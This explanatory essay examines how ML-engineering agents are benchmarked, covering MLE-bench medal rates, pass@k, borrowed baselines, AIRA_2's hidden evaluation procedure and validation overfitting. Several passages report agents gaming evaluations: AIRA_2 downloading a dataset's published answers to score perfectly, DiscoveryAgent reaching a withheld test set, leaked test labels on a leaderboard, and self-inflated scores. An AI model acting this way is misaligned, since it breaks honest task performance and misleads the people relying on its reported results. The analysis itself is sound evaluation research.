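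The repository's instructions recommend running every task at least three times and reporting the mean medal rate with its standard error. The default budget is 24 hours per task on a machine with 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one 24 GB A10 graphics processor (GPU). Evaluators may use other resources if they report them. One run over all 75 tasks can take 1,800 GPU-hours, which helps explain why few teams go beyond three. Evaluators can reduce the compute by running only the 22 low-complexity tasks.

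### One row on either side of the threshold

In an invented competition, the holdout has 240 rows and bronze requires an accuracy of 0.8125, or 195 correct rows. A run with 194 correct rows earns no medal, even though the standard error at that accuracy is about 0.025, or six rows.

Take two pairings that average 0.810 and 0.815 on this holdout, each with a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.015. Their medal rates depend on where the threshold lies:

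| Bronze threshold | Pairing averaging 0.810 | Pairing averaging 0.815 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8125 | 43% | 57% |
| 0.8500 | 0.4% | 1% |

A half-point difference in accuracy produces a 13-point difference in medal rate when scores are close to the medal threshold, but almost no difference when they are far from it.

The difficulty of the holdout matters even more, and further runs can't correct for it. The weaker pairing's medal rate rises from 43 to 93 percent if these 240 rows happen to be one standard error easier than Kaggle's, and falls to 3 percent if they are one standard error harder.

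The MLE-bench repository lists a Kaggle practice competition from May 2022 among its known problems because the top and median human scores are so close. The competition had 1,152 teams, and gold required an AUC of 0.99823, according to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026). The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, averaged 0.9882 over three runs and never won a medal. An AUC 0.01 below the gold threshold therefore counted the same as a crash. The table has about 900,000 rows, so bad luck with the holdout probably doesn't explain the result.

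One small dataset can also account for much of the difference between two agents' scores. The ScienceFlow team tested two reduced versions of its agent on the 22 low-complexity tasks, each worth 4.5 percentage points. The full agent earned medals in 80.3 percent of attempts, compared with 66.7 percent without its mechanism for returning to earlier saved work and 69.7 percent without its controller for computing jobs. On one task, leaf-classification, the full agent won a medal in all three runs and the reduced versions won none. That task, which has a holdout of 99 leaves under MLE-bench's split, accounts for a third of the full agent's lead over the first reduced version and over 40 percent of its lead over the second.

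*MLE-World* (2026) compares several ways of steering an agent on 17 Kaggle tasks, with three runs each. Twelve tasks never produced a gold medal and nine never produced any medal, so they did not help distinguish the methods by medal rate. More than half of the gold medals, 17 of 31, came from one text task with only 50 human teams. One method's gold rate was 9.8 points higher than another's, a difference of five medals, but the average share of human entries it beat was 4.4 points lower. *MLE-World* bases its conclusions on that average share and reports medals only for comparison with other work.

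In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) re-scores published runs from eight benchmarks and argues more generally for graded credit. On ALE-Bench, for instance, contest scores separate the ten best agents, but all ten tie if they are scored only on whether they beat the median human. A higher threshold would separate them only until the best agents passed that too. Medals are still useful because people who don't know what AUC is can understand "would have won bronze".

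For anyone with a table, the overall medal rate may also describe the wrong kind of task. These are figures from the original 2024 experiments:

| Pairing | Medal rate, all tasks | Medal rate, tabular tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 16.9% | 18.9% ± 3.3 |
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 8.7% | 18.8% ± 2.2 |
| AIDE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6% | 20.0% ± 8.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 4.4% | 20.0% ± 7.4 |
| AIDE, Llama 3.1 405B | 3.0% | 17.5% ± 6.1 |

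These five pairings differ by up to 14 points overall, but by no more than 2.5 points on tabular data. A sixth, MLAB with GPT-4o, did poorly on both measures. On tables, the five may have won the same easy medals and missed the same hard ones. The standard errors are large enough that real differences on tables could go undetected, but o1-preview's clear overall lead came from other kinds of data.

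### The average run and the luckiest run

The medal rate averages over runs. Some papers also report the share of tasks on which an agent wins at least one medal in k attempts, often written pass@k. If an agent has made n runs on a task and c of them earned a medal, the estimate for that task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k picked runs come from the failures. With 2 medals in 16 runs, an agent scores 12.5 percent on this task for one attempt and 77 percent for eight.

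The two rates can rank agents very differently. An agent that always wins a medal on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest has a medal rate of 20 percent, and so does one with a one-in-five chance of a medal on every task. With eight attempts per task, the first agent still wins medals on 20 percent of the tasks, while the second wins them on about 83 percent.

In 2024, o1-preview with AIDE earned a medal in 16.9 percent of single attempts and, when given eight attempts per task, earned at least one medal on 34.1 percent of tasks. GPT-4o rose from 8.7 percent with one attempt to 17.0 percent with six. Comparing GPT-4o's six-attempt figure with o1-preview's single-attempt figure would make the two models look nearly equal, although o1-preview's single-attempt rate was about twice GPT-4o's. As with any best-of-k score, a user who wanted the multi-attempt result would have to identify the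 best attempt without the hidden labels.

*ScienceFlow* reports the two rates separately. Its three runs won medals on 54, 53 and 51 of the 75 tasks, an average of 70.2 percent with a standard error of 1.2 points. Counting every task with at least one medal gives 54, or 72.0 percent. The best run also had 54, so the other two runs won no medals on any other tasks. On those 54 tasks, 4 of the 162 attempts won no medal.

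Extra runs therefore barely increased ScienceFlow's coverage, whereas eight attempts doubled o1-preview's. A fourth ScienceFlow run would probably add few new medals. The agent seems unable to win medals on the remaining 21 tasks under these conditions, although it could easily fail to win one in three runs on a task where its chance is small.

The paper's chart of performance over time mixes the two rates. The 46.7 percent at four hours is the share of tasks on which any of the three runs had won a medal by then, while the 70.2 percent at 24 hours is an average. The average at four hours could not be higher than 46.7 percent, so the chart probably understates the improvement. The team explains the difference in an appendix.

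### Who leads, and under what conditions

In April 2026, Disarray led the official leaderboard with a medal rate of 77.8 percent. That entry carries a mark for known leakage, meaning its developers said their agent used leaked test labels. Among the unmarked entries, MLEvolve and PiEvolve tied for first at 61.3 percent. By August, according to *ScienceFlow*, Famou-Agent 2.0 had reached 64.4 percent.

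Papers have since reported higher rates. The highest without test-set feedback is probably the 76.0 percent in *Pro² Agent* (2026), published in November, which is 5.3 points above the next-best agent the paper lists, AIBuildAI-2. But that result comes from one run with 48 hours per task, twice the standard budget, and the paper takes the other agents' results from earlier publications "under their native settings".

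These are some of the settings behind the published rates:

| System | Language model | Hours per task | Runs | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 16 | 16.9% |
| PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 3, some incomplete | 52.0% |
| PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 3, some incomplete | 61.3% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 3 | 65.3% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24 | 3 | 70.2% |
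| Pro² Agent | Gemini models | 48 | 1 | 76.0% |

Other papers vary the protocol further. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) allows six hours on one A10, with three runs per task for the main conditions and one for some of the controls. *Praxist* (2026) reports a single run over the 75 tasks and notes that this gives no estimate of variance. ScienceFlow's three runs ranged from 68 to 72 percent, so a single run could have produced either result.

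Borrowing results across settings was already common in 2025. AutoMind, an agent paper from that year, takes some of its baselines from earlier work and reports both the best and the average of three runs. AutoMLGen, also from 2025, allows 12 hours and marks the entries that come from a single run. Reporting both scores and marking single runs lets readers compare the same kind of score, but they still can't correct for differences in hours or hardware, because nobody knows how the borrowed agent would have done under the new conditions.

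Teams have good reason to borrow baselines. Rerunning ten rival agents three times each under the default settings would take up to 54,000 GPU-hours, plus the language-model bills. Some developers also keep their code private, so outsiders can't rerun those agents.

The time limit alone can outweigh the differences between agents. PiEvolve gained 9.3 points when its time limit rose from 12 to 24 hours with the same language model, although the leaderboard counts its missing runs as failures, which may affect the two figures unequally. ScienceFlow leads MLEvolve by 4.9 points, about 3.4 standard errors, so luck between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. However, ScienceFlow had 24 hours per task, twice as long as MLEvolve. It also ran one speech task, worth at most 1.3 points, with a corrected dataset, while the older results use the faulty one. In ScienceFlow's favour, its language model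 was one of DeepSeek's smaller, cheaper ones.

Hardware seemed to matter little in 2024. AIDE with GPT-4o had a medal rate of 9.1 percent without a GPU, 8.7 percent with one and 10.2 percent with two. These differences were within the noise, and the MLE-bench team found no sign that the agent had tried to use the second GPU. Newer agents do use the extra hardware. ScienceFlow could use up to two GPUs per task, and its developers estimate that its medal rate would be 63.6 percent with only one, below MLEvolve's 65.3 percent.

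That estimate is probably too low. It is based on 48, 48 and 47 medals in the three runs. The detailed results list six medal-winning tasks that used two GPUs, and 54 minus 6 is 48, so the estimate seems to count those tasks as failures. If the team had rerun them on one GPU, the agent might have found a smaller model that still earned bronze. It is therefore unclear whether ScienceFlow or MLEvolve would rank higher with equal hardware and time.

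Some pairs of leaderboard entries share a language model and a time limit. With o1-preview and 24 hours, R&D-Agent has a medal rate of 22.4 percent and AIDE has 17.1 percent (16.9 in the original paper), a gap of more than six standard errors. With DeepSeek-R1 and 12 hours, InternAgent has 36.4 percent and ML-Master 29.3 percent, a gap of about five standard errors. If the hardware was also similar, these pairs are much better evidence about the agent programs than the order at the top of the leaderboard.

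### Nine tables with ten runs each

The simplest way to avoid borrowed baselines is to run every condition in the same study. Au and colleagues did this for the shared bug record described in the TML-bench discussion. Every run used GPT-5-mini with two hours and 22 processor cores. The nine tables are moderate in size and were all released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The full study took over a thousand runs. The team estimates that repeating it with a frontier model would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

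With the bug record, AIDE's gold medals rose from 22 to 38 in 90 runs, and ML-Master's from 18 to 29. The study awards gold for a place in the top 10 percent of the human leaderboard, however many teams competed, but MLE-bench uses that rule only when there are fewer than 100 teams. In a competition with 1,152 teams, the study would give gold to about 115 places, while MLE-bench would give gold to 12 and bronze to 115th place. The comparison between the two conditions is fair because the study applies the same rule to both, but these counts are not comparable with gold rates from the official leaderboard.

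Most of the improvement also comes from two tasks, so the medal totals make large gains on single tables look general. AIDE went from no medals to ten out of ten on S5E3, and ML-Master did the same on GNSS, a satellite-navigation task. If all of those medals were gold, as the context suggests, the other eight tasks gave AIDE six more golds and ML-Master only one. The scores on the two tasks did improve, from 0.888 to 0.954 for AIDE and from 0.813 to 0.953 for ML-Master.

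The study also shows why the choice of control matters. Au and colleagues tested Thompson sampling, a new rule for choosing which branch of the search to explore next. Because the rule works best with many starting drafts, they raised the number from 5 to 20 and compared AIDE with and without the rule at that setting. The rule reduced the number of runs that produced no result from 33 to 15 out of 90. This comparison properly isolates the rule's effect, but ordinary AIDE, with its usual 5 drafts, failed in 17 of 90 runs in the bug-record experiment. If both experiments count failures the same way, the extra drafts nearly doubled the failures and the rule brought them back to about the original level.

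They then added the same rule to MLEvolve and changed nothing else. The new version won on five tables, lost on three and tied on one. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would still win at least five of the eight tables that weren't tied about 36 percent of the time, so the count alone is no evidence for the rule. The margins are more informative. On S5E12, the gain of 0.015 is over three standard errors.

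### One agent with removable parts

*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares the parts of a system rather than complete systems. The researchers used a single agent whose components they could switch on and off separately, and ran over 4,000 controlled experiments on 100 Kaggle competitions.

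Letting the agent run its code, look at the result and revise helped by far the most. Much of the gain came from repairing faulty first drafts, which fits Au and colleagues' finding that avoiding failed runs can matter more than building better models. Memory and explicit planning made little difference. Dividing the work among several agents with fixed roles did worse than using one agent, because coordinating them added overhead.

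A component such as memory or planning that adds nothing to this agent could still help one with a different search method, just as the benefit of a larger model in the flight study depended on the program. The researchers ran 4,000 experiments over 100 competitions, or about 40 per competition, divided among all the configurations, so the average effects across competitions are more reliable than the results for any single table.

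Pinchuk checked for contamination by comparing knowledge cutoffs with competition dates. Chan and colleagues tested for it in 2024 by rewriting all 75 task descriptions so that the competitions were hard to recognise. GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.4 percent. They warn that this result may not hold for later models, and the base model of GPT-4 could already reproduce several rows of one famous Kaggle dataset from memory.

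K-live, the benchmark that accompanies the component study, consists of 25 competitions that were still open, with data from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The human scores are also current, whereas in MLE-bench an agent with 2026 methods can win a medal against people who competed in 2013. But live leaderboards keep changing, and the competitions eventually end. A team that tests a new agent next year can't enter the same 25 competitions under the same conditions, so it would have to rerun the older agents on new ones.

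## AIRA_2: fixing the validation split and keeping it with the evaluator

In MLE-bench the evaluator fixes the holdout, but the agent decides how to check its candidates. Usually it sets aside some labelled rows, scores each candidate on them with its own code and submits the best one. Two runs on the same table may therefore select models using different rows and methods, and either run's scoring code may contain a bug. The evaluator could instead choose the validation rows once, withhold their labels from the agent and compute every score. A team at Meta measured the difference this makes with AIRA_2, an agent it published in March 2026.

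### What agents lose at the final choice

AIRA_2 followed an earlier study by many of the same researchers. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran four agents on the 22 low-complexity MLE-bench tasks, with 24 hours per task. Each agent scored its candidates by five-fold cross-validation. It split the labelled rows into five parts and validated on each part in turn, after training on the other four. At the end, the agent submitted the candidate with the highest score.

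The researchers could also see the test scores, so they checked what would have happened if the agents had used those instead:

| Score that guides the search | Score that picks the final candidate | Change in medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Validation | (usual practice) |
| Validation | Test | 9 to 13 points higher |
| Test | Test | 9.4 to 16.6 points higher |

For two of the agents, using test scores only for the final choice improved results as much as using them throughout. For the other two, which always build on the best-scoring candidate so far, this closed more than 60 percent of the gap. The search had often found a better-scoring model than the one the agent submitted.

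This is an oracle, a hypothetical chooser that uses the test labels, which no real user has. It measures how much a run loses by choosing badly, but it overstates that loss because the highest of several test scores is partly luck. Suppose again that ten bank models are equally good, with a true accuracy of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.015 between their holdout scores. If bronze requires 0.815, a model picked at random has a 16 percent chance of a medal, while the one with the highest holdout score has an 82 percent chance.

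*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, suggests how much of the gain can be luck. In 576 runs of two tasks, the best checkpoint in hindsight beat the final one by 0.028 on the hidden score, and about half of that was grading noise on one of the tasks. Picking the checkpoint with the best development score, which an agent could actually do, changed the hidden score by −0.0008, with a 95 percent interval that included zero. In some runs the development score had reached its maximum, so it couldn't separate the checkpoints.

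Some competitions for people use the oracle as their official rule. In the DrivenData forum thread *How to pick which submission is used as the final one*, an organiser explains that the site automatically uses whichever submission does best on the leaderboard that decides the prizes. A participant objects that this could encourage brute force over careful validation.

Newer agents seem to lose fewer medals when choosing which candidate to submit. *Humanize MLE Agents* covers 1,125 runs on MLE-bench's 75 tasks. In 830 of them the agent saved at least one candidate good enough for a medal, and in 807 it submitted one, a loss of 2 percentage points. Before a final review of the saved candidates, the loss was 3.6 points. The tasks and language models differ from those of Toledo and colleagues, so better selection may not explain the whole change.

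How the work is organised still matters. In Brilliantov and colleagues' comparison of cooperating agents, a single long session lost about 5 points of medal rate at the final choice (55.7 percent, against 60.4 with oracle selection). Three parallel agents lost about 8 points, and nearly 20 when they could message each other (33.3 against 53.0). Separate validation splits could explain part of the loss, but not why messages made it worse.

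### Why an agent's own scores mislead it

Toledo and colleagues also ran their agents for 90 hours. The validation results kept improving, but the best agent's medal rate peaked at about 53 percent and then fell, a pattern they called overfitting.

In *AIRA_2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected three problems with how candidate models are scored. Agents that report their own scores can inflate them, deliberately or not. They also use the same validation score to steer the search and to choose the final model, so a candidate that was lucky once benefits twice. And if each candidate's code makes a new random split, an inferior candidate can survive because its validation rows happened to be easy.

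Bugs can do even more damage. One agent had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether they tied. Its code stored the true outcomes as words but gave the scoring function a list of numbers to match them against, so the function returned an error of zero, a perfect score, for any predictions.

A search that builds on its best candidates will keep returning to such a model. AIRA_2 picks the parent of each new candidate at random, giving the candidate ranked r among N a weight of (N − r + 1)⁵. In a population of ten, it picks the top-ranked candidate 45 percent of the time, so one false perfect score could misdirect nearly half of the later work.

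### How AIRA_2 scores its candidates

Hambardzumyan and colleagues call their procedure Hidden Consistent Evaluation. It works like this:

1. Before any run starts, the evaluator divides the labelled rows at random into a training set (80 percent), a search set (10 percent) and a selection set (10 percent). Every run uses the same division.
2. The agents receive the training rows with their labels. The evaluator keeps the labels of the other two sets.
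3. When an agent finishes a candidate, the evaluator scores it in a separate computing environment and returns only the score on the search set.
4. The search program uses that score to decide which candidates to build on.
5. When time runs out, the evaluator chooses the candidate with the highest score on the selection set, which has played no part in the search.
6. The chosen candidate's test predictions become the submission. Nobody retrains the model on the remaining 20 percent of the labels, though other protocols allow this.

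Someone has to prepare the three sets once for each task. The agents also lose a fifth of their labelled data, and each returned score still reveals a little about the hidden rows.

### What happened without it

The team tested AIRA_2 on 30 MLE-bench tasks, with eight GPUs, the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro and a plan of three runs per task. In one version, the agents went back to making their own splits and reporting their own scores. The figures are average percentile ranks, roughly the share of human entries that the agent beat:

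| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the procedure | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

This is a large effect. AIRA_2 also reached 56.8 at 24 hours with the procedure but only one GPU, so removing the procedure lowered performance as much as removing seven of the eight GPUs. Combining the reported standard errors gives a standard error of about 5.5 points for each of the two later differences, so they are 2.7 and 3.6 standard errors from zero.

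The exact size of the benefit is less certain, because elsewhere in the paper Hambardzumyan and colleagues put it at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. The full system's medal rates are consistent with the planned 90 runs, but the rates for the version without the procedure are consistent with 101. If some tasks had extra runs, that may explain the discrepancy, since averaging over runs would give a slightly different result from averaging over tasks.

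Without the procedure, performance barely changed after the first day. Between 24 and 72 hours, the percentile rank fell by half a point and the medal rate rose from 46.5 to 47.5 percent. With the procedure, the medal rate rose from 57.8 to 61.1 percent over the same period.

### Memorised rows or noisy scores

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the overfitting in earlier work came from noisy evaluation, not from agents memorising their data. They argue that if the search had adapted to the rows in the search set, choosing the final model on those rows should have produced steadily worse test results as the run went on. Instead, test results kept improving for 72 hours, and choosing on the search set worked almost as well as choosing on the untouched selection set. An oracle would have added only about 4 percentile points.

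The evidence against memorisation is fairly good for these tasks, but it is less clear which part of the procedure helped, because the comparison removes the common split, the hidden labels, the evaluator's scoring code and the separate selection set all at once. The selection set probably contributed little, since choosing on the search set did nearly as well. But a few bugs like the false perfect score could have caused much of the difference, and a common split alone wouldn't have prevented them. Letting the agents compute their own scores on the fixed split would have separated the effect of the split from the effect of such bugs.

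The results are also limited evidence about small tables. Most of the 30 tasks involve images, text or a lot of data, so a tenth of the labelled rows is often thousands. For nomad2018, the table of transparent materials, a tenth is 216 rows. AIRA_2 still averaged a percentile rank of 99.7 there after 24 hours, so the small search set did no obvious harm. The researchers expect that real overfitting could appear once agents have more computing power.

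### The precision of a common split

Even without bugs, a shared validation split makes comparisons more precise, for the same reason that a shared holdout does. Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 0.80, and exactly one of them is right on 10 percent of rows. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.10/200) ≈ 0.022 if they are scored on the same 200 rows, and √(2 × 0.80 × 0.20/200) = 0.040 if each is scored on a separate set of 200.

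Separate splits would need 640 rows each to match the precision of 200 shared rows. If one model is really two points better, the worse one scores higher about 19 percent of the time on shared rows and about 30 percent on separate rows.

A long search makes this worse, because each new candidate has to beat the luckiest score so far. Suppose an agent has scored 100 candidates, each on a fresh set of 200 rows, and all have a true accuracy of 0.80. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be around 0.87. A new candidate with a true accuracy of 0.82 has about a 3 percent chance of beating it. If all the candidates share one set of rows, and any two candidates disagree on 10 percent of the rows, the chance rises to about 11 percent, which is still low. Noise can therefore stall a search even without memorisation.

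The agents in the Toledo study used cross-validation, so their candidates could share rows even when the folds differed. Their scores were probably less noisy than scores from these fresh samples of 200.

### The case for more than one split

A common split removes the noise from giving methods different rows, but the shared rows may still be atypical. If two equally good methods disagree on 10 percent of rows, one will lead by at least two points on 37 percent of 200-row splits. More runs on the same split would repeat that lead and make it look more convincing.

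Small tables also have few rows to spare. Here are three ways of using 800 labelled rows to compare two models that disagree on a tenth of them:

| Division | Rows in each training fit | Rows used for comparison | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, search and selection sets (80/10/10) | 640 | 80 | 0.035 |
| Training and validation sets (80/20) | 640 | 160 | 0.025 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 640 | 800 | 0.011 |

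A separate selection set takes up a large share of the rows in a table this small. The AIRA_2 results suggest that one larger validation set might work just as well, but they come from tasks where overfitting to 160 rows wasn't an issue.

Cross-validation makes the best use of the data but takes five fits per candidate. The figure of 0.011 is somewhat optimistic, because the five training sets overlap and their errors are related. An evaluator can keep the benefit of a common split by fixing the folds and running the scoring code. Hiding the labels is harder, because every row is training data in four of the five fits, so an agent that can inspect its training data in every fold will eventually see every label.

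Varying the holdout also helps in the final comparison between agents. Suppose an evaluator can run each agent ten times on a table of 1,000 rows. The run-to-run standard deviation is 0.015, and a 200-row holdout adds an error of 0.022 to the difference between the agents. Ten runs of each agent on one split give the difference a standard error of about 0.023. Two runs of each on five splits with non-overlapping holdouts reduce it to about 0.012, though this also ignores the overlap between training sets. Both agents should be tested on the same five splits.

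So "fixed" should mean that every method gets the same splits, chosen in advance. It needn't mean that there is only one.

### When choosing the split is part of the job

A random split is wrong for some tables. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an audio project in which each row was a pair of performances. The split looked clean because no pair appeared in both the training and the held-out rows, but the same performance could appear in both, as A does in the training pair (A, B) and the held-out pair (A, C). A model could then do well on the held-out pairs partly because it had already learned about A.

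The same thing happens when a patient has several visits or a customer several loans. If the model has to work on new patients, all of a patient's visits belong on the same side of the split. With time-ordered rows, the validation set should come from a later period than the training set, as it did in the flight study. Noticing which split the data needs is part of a data scientist's work, and an evaluator who supplies a correct split has done that part for the agent.

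Supplying a wrong split is worse. AIRA_2's procedure divides the rows at random. If the evaluator applied it to data with repeated visits by the same patients, every run's scores would be misleading in the same way. The scores would still be comparable, and agents could keep improving them for days by learning to recognise patients.

Whether the evaluator should supply the validation splits therefore depends on the benchmark's purpose. To compare how well agents search for models, the evaluator should give them all the same correct splits. To test whether agents can do a whole project alone, the evaluator should let them make their own splits and score the result on new patients or later dates. Running both versions would show how much an agent loses through its own validation, which can't be measured from a single final score.

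*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), a study of a research agent from Stanford, uses both arrangements. The team supplied a validation set for one prediction task and left the choice to the agent on another. The final scores for both tasks came from test sets withheld during the research, so models built in very different ways could still be compared.

One task was to sort variable stars into seven classes. DiscoveryAgent's model had a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) of 86.2 percent, compared with 85.1 for Kosmos, another research agent, and 84.1 for a coding agent running in a loop. The lead over the coding agent was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the lead over Kosmos was not (p = 0.19). These tests compare finished models, not repeated runs of the agents.

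Withholding the labels also has to work in practice. Queen and colleagues found in an audit that their agent had gained access to a test set while developing a model. They went back to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions and repeated the affected work. On a different benchmark, where the task was to answer questions about financial reports, AIRA_2 got a perfect score by downloading the original dataset from the internet and matching the test questions to their published answers.

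## Repeated validation feedback: when an agent overfits the validation set

Even when the validation labels are hidden, every score reveals a little about them. After dozens of scores, an agent can overfit the validation set, meaning that it keeps raising its validation score without getting better at predicting new rows. *AIRA_2* describes this as inevitable in a long search that reuses one validation set, though its agent's test results kept improving for three days.

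### The best of 50 candidates

In the bank example, the best of ten equally good candidates scored about 0.043 above its true accuracy on 200 validation rows, assuming the candidates' errors were independent. With 50 candidates, the best score is on average 2.25 standard errors, or 0.064, too high. If all 50 have a true accuracy of 0.80, the agent reports about 0.86 on average.

The best validation score becomes more inflated as an agent tries more models, but the increase is slow. With 500 candidates, the best score is 0.086 too high. Even so, ranking agents by validation score would put an agent that tried 100 of these models 0.027 ahead of one that tried 10.

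Candidates that share many mistakes inflate the best score less. If d is the share of rows on which exactly one of two candidates is right, the best of k equally good candidates is on average too high by

c(k) · √( d / (2n) ),

where n is the number of validation rows and c(k) is the same factor as for the best of k runs. For 50 candidates and 200 rows:

| Rows on which exactly one of two candidates is right | Best score too high by |
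|---|---|
| 32% (independent errors) | 0.064 |
| 15% | 0.044 |
| 10% | 0.036 |
| 4% | 0.022 |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this overlap for 66 image classifiers. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. An agent that changes one setting at a time could easily produce candidates that overlap even more.

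### Scores that shape the next model

So far the 50 candidates could have been a list written in advance. An agent that reads each score before writing the next model can do more damage. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give an extreme example from competitions with hidden yes-or-no labels. A contestant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least one half, and combines them by majority vote on each row. Every set that survives agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On 200 rows, the expected results are roughly:

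| Submissions | Best single set of guesses | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

When k candidates are fixed in advance, the error in the best score grows roughly as √(ln k / n). Under this attack it grows much faster, as √(k / n). No sensible agent submits random guesses, but Mania and colleagues point out that the attack resembles building an ensemble from whichever models scored well, which many agents do.

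Real competitions show much less overfitting than this. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) compares the public and final rankings of over a hundred Kaggle competitions. Contestants could consult the public ranking throughout, and the final ranking used separate rows. The paper finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variance.

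One explanation is that the models are similar. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose another in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, which is that a successful strategy is usually a short list of familiar choices, too short to contain much information about particular validation rows.

### Passing the strategy on in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested their explanation with Claude Opus agents on eight datasets. Two are tables, one of US census records and one of synthetic gene-expression data with 20,000 columns. The other six involve text or images. On each dataset, an agent they call the explorer repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and received its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. The explorer could not see the validation rows, and only the researchers had the holdout.

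Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, another agent read its notes and code and condensed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then built the model using only this prompt and the training data. If the explorer's score had come from quirks of the validation rows, the fresh agent should have scored lower, because very little information about those rows could fit into the prompt.

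With 32 tokens, the fresh agent matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints, including all eight on the two tabular datasets. The three failures were on image tasks.

However, a score counted as a match if it was no more than 5 percent worse than the explorer's, which is too lenient for the census table. Fresh agents with no strategy in their prompt averaged 0.792 accuracy there, only 3.3 percent below the 0.819 that the final model reached in another of the study's experiments, so they would probably have matched too. The gene-expression table is better evidence, because agents with no strategy scored 0.618 and the final model in that other experiment reached 0.749.

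### One bit per model

In the other experiment, the explorer received one bit of feedback per model instead of a score. This is a variant of Blum and Hardt's ladder, which releases a new score only when it beats the previous best by a margin. The ladder relies on what the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle: a researcher only cares whether a model improved on the previous best. The one-bit version works like this:

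1. Before the run, the evaluator sets a maximum number of queries, T_max, and a maximum number of improvements, K_max.
2. The agent trains a model on the training set and submits it.
3. The evaluator scores the model on the hidden validation set and compares the score with the best so far.
4. If the new score is better, the evaluator stores the model as the new best and replies "improved". Otherwise it replies "not improved". The agent never sees the score.
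5. The run ends when it reaches either maximum, and the stored model is the result.

The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with.

This limits overfitting because the agent's final model depends only on its random choices and the replies it receives. If the random choices are fixed, each possible sequence of replies leads to one model, so someone could in principle list every possible final model before seeing any validation rows. The shorter the list, the less likely it is to contain a model that suits those rows by luck.

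If seven of 50 queries bring improvements, and the first query always counts as one, the other six can be placed in about 14 million ways, so specifying one placement takes about 24 bits. Exact accuracy on 200 rows can take 201 values, so the 49 scores an agent sees before its fiftieth model could carry up to 375 bits.

Bertran and colleagues turn this count into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation accuracy at every improvement is within ε_j of the true accuracy, where

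ε_j = √( ln(2N_j / δ_j) / (2n) ).

Here j is the index of the improvement, n is the number of validation rows, and N_j is the number of reply sequences with exactly j improvements, which is the number of ways to choose j − 1 queries from T_max − 1. δ_j is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails at improvement j, and the δ_j sum to at most δ.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. For one model fixed in advance, the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Multiplying this bound by N_j, the number of models on the list, setting the result equal to δ_j and solving for ε gives ε_j. The evaluator has to fix both maximums before the run, and the rows must be independent. The formula covers accuracy and other averages of per-row scores between 0 and 1, so it does not apply directly to AUC.

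The study used 50 queries, seven improvements and δ = 0.05, divided equally. These are the resulting widths either way, in percentage points:

| Validation rows | First improvement | Fourth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 11.9 | 19.7 | 23.5 |

With 200 rows, the guarantee is nearly useless. Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter version for accuracy, but for a validation accuracy of 0.81 at the seventh improvement, it still gives an interval from 0.59 to 0.94. Under the simpler formula, an interval 5 percentage points wide at the seventh improvement would require about 4,400 validation rows.

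The widths are worst-case limits, so the actual error will usually be much smaller. Even for a single model tested once on 200 rows, Hoeffding's inequality gives a width of 9.6 points, while the usual 95 percent interval at an accuracy of 0.80 is about 5.5 points either way. The corresponding bound for 32-token prompts with 100,000 possible tokens is weaker still, allowing an error of 20 points with 5,000 rows and 98 points with 200.

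### What one-bit feedback cost

On all eight datasets, the explorer's holdout results with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat its results with full scores. Each condition had only three runs, too few to show that less feedback is better, but a large loss would probably have been visible. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

Bertran and colleagues also tried to cause overfitting, to check that their prompt test could detect it. They gave the explorer the validation rows with their labels and told it that its sole objective was to maximise validation performance. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the holdout score. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts failed to reproduce the validation score at all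 38, and at 6 of the other 64.

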